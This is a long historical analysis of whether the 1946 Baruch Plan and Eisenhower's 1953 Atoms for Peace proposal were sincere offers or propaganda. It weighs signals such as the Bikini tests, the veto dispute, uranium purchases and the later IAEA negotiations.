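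Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey as one of Soviet resources, but Baruch asked the Authority to survey the whole world's. Although the survey applied equally to both sides, they could not make equal use of the results, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to drop on an American mine. Wallace complained to Truman in July that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans would go on making bombs through most of the process.

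Even an insincere American government would have gained more than it lost from the plan's early steps, so its willingness to take them could not show whether its offer was sincere.

The hidden veto does not prove bad faith either. It was already in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which left the handover of the bombs until the end. People who wanted international control had proposed almost the same order of steps as people who may not have wanted it.

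The order also made sense for a country that held a monopoly and faced a closed state. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first and the Soviet Union had then kept the inspectors out, the Americans would have lost their main protection and learned nothing. They had few other means of resisting a Soviet advance in Europe, because they were sending their soldiers home. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. The Soviet Union had itself accepted the principle of stages. The General Assembly resolution that created the commission, which passed without a dissenting vote, called for separate stages, each building confidence for the next.

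A sincere monopolist could still have accepted some serious loss of its own at the time of the survey. It could have halted bomb production while the Authority mapped the mines, or placed some of its bomb material in international hands, as Eisenhower proposed in 1953 that both sides do. American officials had already considered a looser sequence in a State Department plan of December 1945, which allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the version he presented in Moscow, which upset Truman, and he had to put them back. The absence of any early American sacrifice suggests reluctance, but it is weak evidence because sincere governments also find such sacrifices dangerous.

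### What the Americans did during the talks

On 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and it exploded another under water there later that month. To Moscow, the United States would probably have seemed to be studying how to use the weapon at sea while offering to abolish it.

The tests are nevertheless poor evidence about the offer. The armed services had begun planning them before Truman appointed Baruch in March, and Zaidi and Dafoe mention them as an example of rivalry between the services over atomic weapons. Truman would have let them go ahead if he did not want international control, but he might also have done so if he did, to keep peace with his admirals. Postponing them until the commission had reported would have been better evidence, since the results would matter much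 less if the bombs were about to be eliminated.

The same is true of bomb production. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the United States had about 7 bombs at the end of 1946 and 13 a year later. At that rate, a six-month halt would have meant about three fewer bombs. That was a large share of a tiny arsenal, but the arsenal would still have been the only one in the world. In October Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, concluded that stopping production would "in no way induce the Russians" to accept inspection. He had just heard a Soviet diplomat say that Moscow wanted complete freedom from outside control. Lindsay may well have been right, but a halt would also have been a signal to everyone else. The United States could not get credit for having so few bombs, because the number was secret. Even Truman did not learn it until 1947, and it shocked him.

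American uranium purchases are harder to reconcile with a sincere offer. General Groves had been trying to corner the world's uranium ore through the Combined Development Trust, and in December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97% of world output. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes how the authorities removed the richest source, the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, from maps. The United States kept control of the mine after the war to deny its ore to the Soviet Union.

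These purchases were an index, in Jervis's sense, because Groves hid them and so was not trying to impress anyone. An official who expected an international body to take over the mines within a few years would have had less reason to corner the ore supply. But Groves started buying before any plan existed, and even a sincere government would have wanted the ore as insurance until a treaty took effect. The purchases are some evidence against the offer's sincerity, mainly because they gave American officials another advantage that an agreement would take away. Outsiders who did not know about the purchases could infer nothing from them.

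Other governments could read the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress approved on 26 July. Historians usually call it the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a class of secret "restricted data". It also banned the exchange of information on industrial uses with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Wu thinks these restrictions may have made other countries doubt that the Americans would give up their monopoly. But under the act, a treaty on international control would override any conflicting provision. That clause shows that somebody was allowing for the possibility of a treaty, though it required the United States to give up nothing unless one came into force.

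American atomic secrecy reveals little about intentions towards Moscow in particular, because Congress would not share atomic secrets even with Britain, a close ally that had helped build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed on full atomic collaboration after the war, but in April 1946 Truman told the British that he took this to cover only basic science. The McMahon Act then made it illegal to give them more. An essay in The New York Review of Books takes the treatment of Britain as proof that American domestic politics ruled out a generous offer to anyone, whatever the Soviet Union was like, though it falls short of proof.

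Baruch's appointment is some evidence about whether the United States could have carried out its offer. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed to confirm him without a hearing only after Baruch promised in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement without the consent of Congress. A president needed a negotiator whom senators trusted whether he wanted a treaty or only wanted to avoid a quarrel at home.

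### The refusal to trade and the December vote

Baruch presented his plan as "a basis for beginning our discussion", and in July his delegation submitted three memoranda explaining it in more detail. American officials argued among themselves about the veto, but according to the Department of Energy they never considered concessions on the core of the plan. Within days of hearing Gromyko's counter-proposal, Baruch's team leaked to the press that the United States could not accept it, without openly rejecting it.

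The refusal to compromise on the veto is better evidence of American intentions than the refusal to compromise on inspection. A government would have insisted on inspection whether it wanted agreement or feared it, because it had no other way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was complying. The veto clause gave the Americans very little, as senior people in their own government were telling them. A government that wanted agreement had good reason to trade the clause for something useful, such as wider access for inspectors, while one that feared agreement had good reason to keep it. This evidence falls well short of proof, because Baruch's pride and his public speeches could also explain the refusal.

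The vote at the end of the year suggests the same. On 5 December Baruch put forward proposals for the commission's report to the Security Council. A cable from Gromyko, published in translation by the Wilson Center (1946), lists the main findings, which included that atomic energy was not essentially a domestic matter and that control required a treaty and a single international system. On 31 December ten of the twelve members voted for the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch and his staff then resigned, saying that the regular American representative at the United Nations should speak in the Security Council.

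Ten votes could not put the plan into effect, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council and nobody could inspect Soviet territory without Soviet consent. The vote did produce a public record of ten governments in favour and the Soviet Union abstaining. Such a record is much more useful to a government that wants its rival to take the blame than to one that still hopes to persuade that rival.

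Baruch's timing was also odd. In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, added inspection bodies to his own proposals. On 14 December a committee of the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reduction that used most of his wording. Before forcing a vote, Baruch could have asked what these inspectors would be allowed to see. In his defence, the commission's report was due by the end of the year, and six months of argument had not moved either side on the main points. The talks also continued after he left, though Wu suggests this was because of pressure from American allies and world opinion.

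### The evidence in the Americans' favour

The Americans published an unusual amount of technical detail. Baruch offered delegates the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and a Senate committee's monograph on atomic energy. A week after his speech, The Spectator (1946) called for "a truce to great speeches" and a factual study of what atomic power could do. The commission's Scientific and Technical Committee made a similar study over the summer, relying mainly on American publications. In October it reported finding no scientific reason to suppose that effective control was technologically impossible. The Soviet member called the information "limited and incomplete".

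He had a point, since information about how to build bombs came in the later stages of the plan, and Groves had backed the release of the Smyth Report to justify the money he had spent and to mark out what scientists could discuss in public. Still, the detailed scheme of mines, reactors and licences in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report is good evidence that it was meant seriously. A propagandist has little use for such detail, because it gives critics something to attack, as the dispute over denaturing showed.

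The March report is weaker evidence about the government, because most of the people who wrote it no longer had any part in the policy by June. The members of the Acheson committee and its board of consultants declined to continue under Baruch, partly so that they could criticise him if they disagreed. Baruch filled his delegation with bankers and businessmen. One of the bankers, John Hancock, complained that scientists carried their "inelasticity" over into politics. Outsiders who knew about this change could have seen that the report's seriousness was no longer a good guide to American policy.

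The scale of the offer is also some evidence of sincerity. The United States would eventually have given up its bombs, its plants and the right to do research on atomic explosives. In June the chance that Moscow would accept was low but not negligible. Byrnes had gone to Moscow the previous December expecting resistance, and was surprised by how readily the Soviets cooperated on the new commission. If Stalin had publicly accepted the plan, an immediate withdrawal would have embarrassed Truman. But the hidden veto and the Senate would have given him chances to withdraw later, so he was risking less than the final column of concessions suggests.

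### The Soviet counter-offer

Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal on 19 June. He called for a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Two committees would then work on exchanging scientific information and on ways to ensure compliance.

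Under this offer, the United States would lose every bomb it had within three months, while the Soviet Union would give up only weapons it did not yet have. Inspection would come later, if at all, and the Soviet Union could block it. This gave Moscow a hidden veto of its own, because it could wait until the American bombs were gone, reject every proposal for inspection, and continue its own programme in secret. The demand that the Americans disarm first was also a joker, because no American government could have accepted it. Joseph Nogee, quoted by Wu, wrote that Gromyko's proposals "really constituted no plan at all".

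The Soviet proposal could also have been sincere. The Soviet Union had no bomb and faced a rival that had used it twice and had air bases around the world, so it had good reason to want the bombs gone before it let foreigners map its mines. But a country that is behind loses nothing by proposing a ban, sincerely or not, so the proposal alone revealed almost nothing about Soviet intentions. China is in a similar position on AI today.

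Soviet diplomats later moved further in public than the Americans did. David Holloway describes the change in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), using cables between Molotov and Stalin. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that his country looked weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. About two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it did not address control, and he suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later.

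The cables suggest that Molotov did this to repair a weakness in the Soviet public case, though a newspaper reader might have taken it as a sign of growing sincerity. Holloway concludes that such close attention does not mean that Molotov or Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. By the test of acceptance, the Soviet offer was propagandistic, because the Soviet programme would have continued even if the Americans had destroyed all their bombs.

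This also limits what changes to a proposal can show. A concession from the side that is ahead is better evidence of sincerity than similar words from the side that is behind. Molotov could add a sentence about inspectors at almost no risk, because he kept the veto and did not define what the inspectors would do. If Baruch had given up the veto clause, the plan would have been harder for Moscow to refuse, and Soviet acceptance would have put the American atomic monopoly at risk.

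### What the private record shows

Most historians agree that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was a sincere offer. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Barton Bernstein and Gregg Herken for this. Historians disagree about whether Baruch and Truman were sincere.

Shane Maddock takes the harshest view. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he believes Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Herken's account gives more weight to vanity and caution. Baruch wanted a plan with his own name on it and abandoned international control once it was clear he could not have it on his terms. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko emphasise the wish to blame Moscow for any failure. They also think Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

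These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because American aims changed over the year. Early in 1946 Truman was interested enough to let his officials prepare a real proposal. By the middle of the year he had decided that concessions would not restrain the Soviet Union, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that his administration was negotiating only for propaganda. The text of the offer had hardly changed by then, but the government had lost interest in it. The type shift problem arose here within months, without an election.

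One of Baruch's remarks suggests that the plan fell somewhere between a sincere offer and propaganda. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes him as saying that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", because it had the bomb and the Soviets did not. He sounds more like a negotiator who would have accepted Soviet agreement on his own terms, and was otherwise content to keep the monopoly, than a man hoping for a refusal. Oppenheimer, according to Summerscales, later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

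The test of acceptance therefore gives a mixed result. If the Soviet Union had accepted everything in June, the United States would probably have begun the early stages, which favoured the United States. Truman and the Senate would have been much less likely to go through with the last stage. An offer is not sincere if its makers would carry out only the parts that benefit them, even if they did not intend it as a trick.

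### Which signals were informative

The Bikini tests, continued bomb production, the secrecy of the McMahon Act and the demand for verification first were all consistent with either a sincere offer or a propagandistic one. So were the grand scale of the offer and the Soviet call for an immediate ban. The published detail was good evidence about the intentions of the scientists who wrote the March report, but not about those of the officials who took over from them. The most informative signals were the American refusal to trade away a clause of little value and the push for a vote that could not bring the plan into force. Both suggested that the US government did not much want agreement, and the private record supports this for the second half of 1946.

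Invented figures show how large the difference might be. Suppose an observer in June thought the American offer was equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 80% of sincere governments and 90% of insincere ones would have gone ahead with the Bikini tests, the tests should have lowered the observer's estimate of sincerity only from 50% to 47%. If 40% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones would have refused to compromise on the veto, that refusal alone should have lowered it from 50% to 33%. The December vote should have lowered it further, but by less than it would have alone, because Baruch, a stubborn man, was responsible for both the refusal and the vote.

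## Was Atoms for Peace a genuine offer?

President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan had stalled. The United States no longer had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and in August the Soviet Union had tested a device that drew part of its force from a thermonuclear reaction. Eisenhower's speech, *Atoms for Peace* (1953), proposed that the governments "principally involved" give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international atomic energy agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity in countries short of power.

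The offer was much smaller than Baruch's. Eisenhower did not ask anyone to stop making bombs, close a plant or admit an inspector. He named no quantities, left the ratio of contributions to be settled in private talks, and said that the first contributions would be small. He presented the lack of inspection as an advantage, saying that the pool could start without the suspicions that any worldwide system of control would arouse. Yet he said that the plan he hoped to put to Congress would "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles".

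The speech contained a second offer, which the American press largely overlooked. The General Assembly had suggested in November that the main powers meet in private to look for a way out of the arms race, and Eisenhower said the United States was "instantly prepared" to do so. The pool and the private talks should be judged separately, because the evidence supports different conclusions about each.

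### From Operation Candor to the pool

The speech began as a plan to alarm the American public, within limits. Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* traces it to a report that Eisenhower received in February 1953 from a State Department panel under Robert Oppenheimer. The panel thought that within five or ten years the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to destroy American society, even if the United States had many more. It wanted the government to tell the public candidly about the arms race, including the number of weapons. It also advised leaving the UN disarmament talks, which it considered hopeless and misleading.

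Officials named the subsequent publicity plan Operation Candor. The job of drafting a speech went to C. D. Jackson, a Time-Life executive who had become Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, the use of information to influence enemies, allies and neutrals. Ira Chernus, a scholar of Eisenhower's rhetoric, argues in *Candor And Korea* that the plan had nothing to do with proposing arms control. Jackson wanted Americans to get used to a lasting national emergency. Sherman Adams, the White House chief of staff, called the project "fiber-toughening for the long pull". In March, Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had agreed that the taboo on using atomic weapons would somehow have to end.

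Jackson's drafts kept failing because each one turned into a gruesome account of destruction. Eisenhower thought frightened people would not reach an intelligent understanding, and he wanted to give them some hope as well. While on holiday in Denver in August, he had the idea that the United States and the Soviet Union might each give the United Nations "X Kilograms of fissionable material" for peaceful uses. He passed it to Jackson and others on 10 September. The pool was the President's own idea, but he had it while looking for a hopeful ending to a speech.

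Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, at first saw no practical advantage in Atoms for Peace. He then wrote his own plan, which assumed that nobody could enforce an agreement with the Soviet Union. Any proposal therefore had to benefit the United States even if Moscow rejected it. That reasoning fits an offer made for strategic advantage, but Strauss's plan would have restricted weapons far more than the proposal in Eisenhower's speech.

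| | Strauss's plan, autumn 1953 | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | The IAEA after 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bomb material | All uranium and thorium mines close for ten years; each country keeps one reactor, for research isotopes | No limit | No limit |
| Contributions | A fixed amount every month from each nuclear country | Small at first, with ratios to be negotiated | Voluntary pledges, which members hardly used |
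| Storage | Diluted in underground tanks on a remote island, or scattered over many sites | A guarded international bank | Mostly left with the country that made the pledge |
| Inspection | No international control of plants inside the United States or the Soviet Union | Not needed to begin | Inspection of civil projects, by agreement |

The mine closures and reactor shutdowns would have slowed both bomb programmes, but the speech included neither. Hewlett and Holl describe Eisenhower's strategy as one of small steps that were easy for the public to follow, which may explain why he left them out. The Pentagon was also hostile. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson and his deputy attacked the fifth draft ten days before the speech, and it barely survived.

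### What equal contributions would have cost each side

Equal contributions would have hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of critical lecture notes, explains why. In 1950, American planners estimated that the Soviet Union could knock out the hundred largest American cities once it had 200 bombs, assuming half reached their targets. They expected it to have that many by mid-1954. If both countries contributed equally to a pool, the United States would keep its superiority, while the Soviet Union might never reach 200 bombs. Eisenhower and his staff called this "Baruch by the backdoor".

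Two days after the speech, Eisenhower recorded his reasons for giving it in a diary entry that the archive CVCE reproduces as *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower* (1953). In the passage historians usually quote, he reckoned that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position.

Simple arithmetic shows that Eisenhower's claim was right. If the United States has *A* units of material and the Soviet Union has *S*, and the United States gives *k* units for every Soviet one, the ratio between the two stockpiles moves in America's favour whenever *k* is less than *A*/*S*. In 1953 the United States had about 1,200 nuclear weapons, and later Western estimates give the Soviet Union about 120. Counting each weapon as one unit, the ratio was roughly 10 to 1. If each side gave 60 units, it would rise to 19 to 1. If the United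 States gave 180 and the Soviet Union 60, it would still rise to 17 to 1. Eisenhower could even have offered five times the Soviet contribution and still improved America's relative position.

These examples assume that the Soviet Union gives up half its stockpile, whereas Eisenhower proposed that the first contributions be small. If the Soviet Union had 120 bombs, made enough material for 100 more a year and gave 5% of that new material to the pool, it would reach 200 bombs only about two weeks later than otherwise. Strauss had also warned Eisenhower that the pool would not delay the danger by much if the Soviets perfected hydrogen bombs, which need less fissile material for the same explosive power.

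The pool that Eisenhower described in public would therefore have required the United States to give up almost nothing, even if the Soviet Union had accepted it immediately. An insincere government could have made the same offer without much worry. The offer contained no joker (a condition meant to make the other side refuse) and did not need one, because the Americans would gain a little in the arms race if the Soviets accepted and would gain in public opinion if they refused.

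### Propaganda, policy or a first step

Martin Medhurst, a historian of rhetoric, argued in 1987 that Eisenhower's speech was carefully made Cold War persuasion, intended to win a psychological victory over the Soviet Union. Kenneth Osgood's *Total Cold War* (2006) extends this argument to the worldwide publicity campaign that followed, which associated the atom with medicine and cheap power while the United States built more bombs. Medhurst relied mainly on drafts and memoranda in the Eisenhower Library, and Osgood on the records of the government bodies that ran the campaign. American information officers were told to play down their country's role as initiator and donor and to explain what atomic energy could do for ordinary people.

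The best document for this view is a letter to Eisenhower of 29 December 1953, published as *The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President*. The Soviet government had just replied to the speech, agreeing to talk but repeating its old demands for general disarmament. Jackson was pleased, and wrote that his side had foreseen exactly this reply, which was almost the only one Moscow could give "short of admitting that they had been hopelessly trapped". He suggested leaking news of an American task force and finding a foreign diplomat, preferably French, to criticise the Soviet reply. He also said he had assured officials that Eisenhower never meant the talks to interfere with the planned build-up of atomic weapons.

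Jackson's letter is strong evidence of how he saw the speech, but weaker evidence of what Eisenhower wanted. A psychological-warfare adviser had good reason to describe events as a success for his own field. The letter also contains proposals that a pure propagandist would not need, such as paying for a power reactor in Berlin. In his reply of 31 December, summarised in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*, Eisenhower approved the follow-up measures, if Dulles and Strauss agreed, but had reservations about what Jackson said on disarmament. He did not think the American lead in nuclear weapons should settle the question, because such weapons might favour whichever country was willing to strike first.

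Chernus's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*, by contrast, treats the speech as an act of policy in its own right, as well as a justification for policies already chosen. He calls Eisenhower's broader aim "apocalypse management", which means controlling a permanent danger without expecting to end it. He also argues that Eisenhower's words forced him into a position he had not intended to take. Chernus uses National Security Council minutes, the papers of Jackson and his colleagues, and American press coverage. His account explains better than Medhurst's why the speech had effects that its writers did not plan.

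The more favourable view is that Eisenhower wanted to start disarmament with a step small enough for Moscow to take. The main evidence is the diary, the message of 10 September and the speech itself. Jackson's memorandum also gives some support, since it describes the pool as partly a way to give substance to the offer of private talks. Every comprehensive plan since 1946 had failed over inspection, so it was reasonable to try something that did not require it. The CIA's *Initial World Reaction to President Eisenhower's Address* quotes *The Times* of London, which welcomed "a first practical step" that could come before agreement on a full disarmament plan.

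This view probably describes Eisenhower's own hopes fairly well. But a small first step builds trust only if an untrustworthy government would hesitate to take it, and neither side had much to lose by giving up a few kilograms. Either government could have joined the pool, taken credit for it and kept making bombs at almost the same rate. Cooperation on these terms might have given officials some practice in working together, but it would have revealed little about what either government would do when more was at stake.

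The offer of private talks is harder to defend as genuine. Three weeks after Eisenhower made it, the State and Defense departments were having what Jackson called "a major rhubarb" over what it meant. Robert Bowie, who directed policy planning at the State Department, thought the speech committed the United States to discussing atomic disarmament separately from armies and conventional weapons. Frank Nash of the Defense Department replied that this would be "defense suicide", because the United States was outnumbered in conventional forces and was rebuilding its defences around atomic weapons. Eisenhower wanted a meeting to examine the question. It is hard to call the offer sincere when the government had not decided what it would accept, although the government was too confused for the offer to have been a well-planned deception.

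### What Washington did next

According to declassified US government figures, the American stockpile grew about sixteenfold, from about 1,170 weapons in 1953 to about 18,640 in 1960. Eisenhower had told the General Assembly that the stockpile "increases daily", and he had not offered to stop. The growth therefore broke no promise about the pool, but it defeated his hope that the pool would begin to reduce the world's destructive power. It also fits what Jackson said about the planned build-up.

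The change in American law is more favourable evidence. Under the McMahon Act of 1946, the government could not have shared fuel and reactor technology as Eisenhower proposed. Congress replaced it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed civil nuclear cooperation with countries that signed an agreement and promised not to use the help for weapons. If Eisenhower had never asked for such a law, that would have been strong evidence against him. His request is weaker evidence in his favour because he had other reasons to make it. American companies already wanted to own and sell reactors, and Gordon Dean, Strauss's predecessor, had called for a more flexible law in June 1953, before anyone had thought of the pool.

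The new law also let the United States bypass the agency. It signed its first bilateral agreement, with Turkey, in 1955, and dozens more by the end of the decade. These agreements let the United States choose the recipient, sell American equipment and take the credit. A country that could get a research reactor and its fuel directly from the United States had little reason to apply to an international body that was still being set up.

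The United States set aside more uranium-235 for bilateral agreements than for the future International Atomic Energy Agency. In February 1956 Eisenhower made 20,000 kilograms available for sale or lease to other countries under bilateral agreements. That autumn he promised the agency 5,000 kilograms and said the United States would match other members' contributions until mid-1960. The Soviet Union promised 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The American pledge was by far the largest, but it required little of the United States until a country asked for the material, and few did. The agency's first significant supply transaction, in 1959, was three tonnes of natural uranium from Canada for a Japanese research reactor.

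The agency therefore never held a large international bank of fissile material. This shows that the US government put more effort into the programme it controlled alone, but not that its pledge was false, since it did not refuse to deliver. It acted roughly as a government would if it cared mainly about exports and influence. If its main aim had been to reduce both sides' supply of bomb material, it would have tried harder to get other countries to use the pool.

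### How Moscow went from objecting to drafting

In private talks in March 1954, according to *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program*, Soviet officials asked how the United States could hope to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by spreading power reactors, which produce plutonium. It was a good question, and the Americans had not prepared for it. Eisenhower and Strauss had thought about how to stop someone from seizing the material in the pool, for instance by diluting it so heavily that one bomb's worth would fill a supertanker, but they had not considered the new material that reactors would make.

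Bowie's staff at the State Department then studied the problem and recommended that the agency itself run the plants that enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The idea resembled the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme of 1946, but it applied only to countries receiving help. The recommendation was never carried out. The agency did not yet exist, and only four countries knew how to do such work.

By the autumn of 1954 the Americans were saying they would create the agency with their allies if Moscow stayed out. The General Assembly endorsed the project unanimously in December. In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to take part and offered its 50 kilograms. That August its scientists attended a large conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of the atom. Early in 1956 the Soviet Union was one of twelve countries that revised the draft Statute, the agency's founding treaty. A conference of 81 countries adopted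 the Statute that October, and the agency came into being in July 1957.

Moscow could join without trusting Eisenhower. Once the agency was going to exist anyway, staying out would have left it to the Americans and annoyed developing countries that wanted reactors. As a member, the Soviet Union could influence the rules in exchange for 50 kilograms of fissile material. The original offer required little of either country, which made it easy for the United States to make and eventually easy for the Soviet Union to accept.

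The Soviet delegates were also less worried about plutonium in 1956 than their colleagues had seemed in 1954. James Wadsworth, the American negotiator, proposed that countries receiving help with power reactors give the agency their spent fuel, which contains the plutonium, for safekeeping. This largely answered the earlier Soviet objection. India and other developing countries opposed the proposal as a restriction on their independence, and the Soviet Union sided with them. When the talks stalled, Washington told Wadsworth to give way. The Statute still let the agency call in surplus plutonium, but the agency never set up a working system for doing so.

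The Soviet objection of 1954 was correct, even if the officials who raised it mainly wanted a reason to refuse. American officials could have learned from it without deciding whether Moscow was sincere. By the time they had a partial remedy, they wanted the agency too much to insist on that remedy.

### How the offer came to bind its maker

Governments had reacted to the speech as though the agency was going to exist. India's delegate V. K. Krishna Menon called it "very important" and said that success would depend on how people joined in. Yugoslav newspapers were nearly all favourable. As more countries planned around American help, Washington would disappoint more of them by dropping the idea. This was an unplanned form of tying hands. Jackson had worked to make the proposal famous so that refusing it would do the Soviets serious harm, and its fame also made it harder for the Americans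 to abandon.

According to *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program*, Washington gave Wadsworth this instruction partly because Eisenhower wanted nothing to endanger the creation of the agency. In 1956 he also proposed that both superpowers stop producing fissile material for weapons, and the agency might one day have checked that they did. Without an agency, that proposal would have looked empty, so he could not easily let Atoms for Peace fail.

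The production cutoff met the usual objection to proposals from the country that is ahead. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* quotes the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin asking why his country should accept when the United States had been producing fissile material for five years longer. Eisenhower knew that a cutoff would leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability", but he also said of the build-up that "we can't go on the way we are". As with the pool, he seems to have wanted a safer world in which the United States stayed ahead.

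The pool was supposed to be the centre of the agency that came out of the negotiations, but it became a minor service. Inspection, which Eisenhower had been glad to avoid, became the agency's most important work, because someone had to check what countries did with the reactors it was going to help them build. In the 1960s the United States began transferring the inspections required by its bilateral agreements to the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then required all members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. Neither Jackson, in his drafts, nor Strauss, in his plan, had foreseen anything like that.

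By the test of acceptance, the pool was a sincere offer. When the Soviet Union eventually agreed to take part, the United States helped found the agency and promised it more material than all the other members together, and the Senate approved the Statute. The offer was also propaganda in the ordinary sense, because its planners chose its timing and much of its content for their effect on opinion, but that alone does not make it propagandistic in the narrower sense used so far. Jackson expected the Soviets to be evasive, and probably enjoyed it when they were. But he had left the White House by 1956, and his preference did not decide what the government did that year.

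An offer can therefore become more sincere after its maker announces it. After 1953 the American government gained a reason to keep the Atoms for Peace offer, which had begun partly as a way to end a speech. Something similar happened in the 1980s with the "zero option" on missiles in Europe. In 1946, by contrast, the American government lost interest in an offer whose text stayed almost the same. A recipient who suspects propaganda may still do well to accept in public and ask for a date, a quantity and a drafting committee. The recipient risks little if the first steps require it to give up little. Otherwise it could lose a lot before the maker becomes bound, as the Soviet Union would have done by letting the Baruch Plan's survey go ahead.

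Publicity can bind a government to only some of its proposals. It held the United States to creating an agency, which was specific, popular and inexpensive. Reducing the American stockpile would have been a greater sacrifice, but Eisenhower had never said by how much or by when, so no one could accuse him of breaking a promise.

### Did the programme spread the bomb?

The most serious criticism of Atoms for Peace is that it helped countries acquire nuclear weapons. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* lists nine whose weapons efforts benefited from the exchange of technology that the program began: India, Pakistan, Israel, South Korea, North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Syria and Taiwan. At Geneva in 1955 the Americans displayed a small research reactor, and the French went further by publishing what they knew about extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The clearest case is India, which made the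 plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor with American heavy water, after promising both countries that the use would be peaceful.

The inspections were weak as well. Witnesses at congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 acknowledged that the agency would probably detect a diversion only after it had happened, and that as much as 10% of the material in fuel production could go unaccounted for. Congress went ahead with the programme knowing this. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), cited in the lecture notes, found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats.

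Defenders reply that the knowledge would have spread anyway. Secrecy had not stopped the Soviet Union or Britain from building bombs, and by the mid-1950s Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union could all export reactors. Israel got its Dimona reactor from France and North Korea its first research reactor from the Soviet Union, so the American programme is hard to blame for either. Most of the countries that received American reactors never built a bomb. By offering help, the United States also got governments to accept inspections they would otherwise have had little reason to allow.

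The reply is convincing about the long run but less so about the 1950s. Other suppliers would have appeared, but the United States had the most to offer at first and could have demanded more in return, including the spent fuel. The Indian reactor shows that civil help can lead to a bomb, but India got the reactor through bilateral deals with no international inspection, which is an argument for having given the agency more of the work.

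None of this suggests that Eisenhower wanted more countries to have the bomb. His administration was worried about a Soviet knockout blow, and it judged the agency largely by whether it would delay one. It also thought it had plenty of time to deal with plutonium, because Eisenhower doubted that nuclear power would be economical for at least another decade, if ever. Yet in the speech he had told the General Assembly that peaceful power from the atom was "no dream of the future" and promised it in abundance to the countries that needed it most.

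## Do the signals hold up in other Cold War cases?

The Baruch Plan and Atoms for Peace cannot show that a signal works, because the same country made both offers within eight years and it is easy to find a signal that fits a known outcome. Four later cases allow a further test, because subsequent events or newly opened archives reveal more about what those who made the offers would have done.

Of the four cases, only Ronald Reagan's proposal to give the Soviet Union American missile defences was an offer by a technology leader to share its technology. The others concerned armies, bombs and missiles that both sides already had or were about to deploy, so they are better evidence about how governments signal in general than about how a technology leader behaves.

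### The Soviet proposals of May 1955

Early in 1955 Moscow was still calling for the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks. The British and French plan of June 1954 would have started eliminating nuclear weapons only after all cuts in conventional forces were complete. On 19 April 1955 Britain and France offered to start after three-quarters of the cuts. The Soviet delegate criticised the new offer for weeks, then on 10 May presented a plan that adopted it.

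Anthony Nutting, a British minister, described the rest of the Soviet plan to Parliament in June (Hansard, 1955). Moscow had accepted the Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It had also accepted a single control organ for the whole programme. According to figures the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave later, his country had about 5.8 million people under arms in 1955, roughly twice as many as the United States, so equal ceilings would have required far larger cuts from Moscow. Getting rid of nuclear weapons, however, would have been a greater sacrifice for the Americans.

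The plan also included political demands about foreign bases and Germany, which Western officials thought Moscow could use to delay disarmament indefinitely. Nutting could not tell whether the control organ would have enough power. He still called the change "an important step forward", and NZPA's *Accent On Disarmament At Four-Power Talks* reported a similar mood in London.

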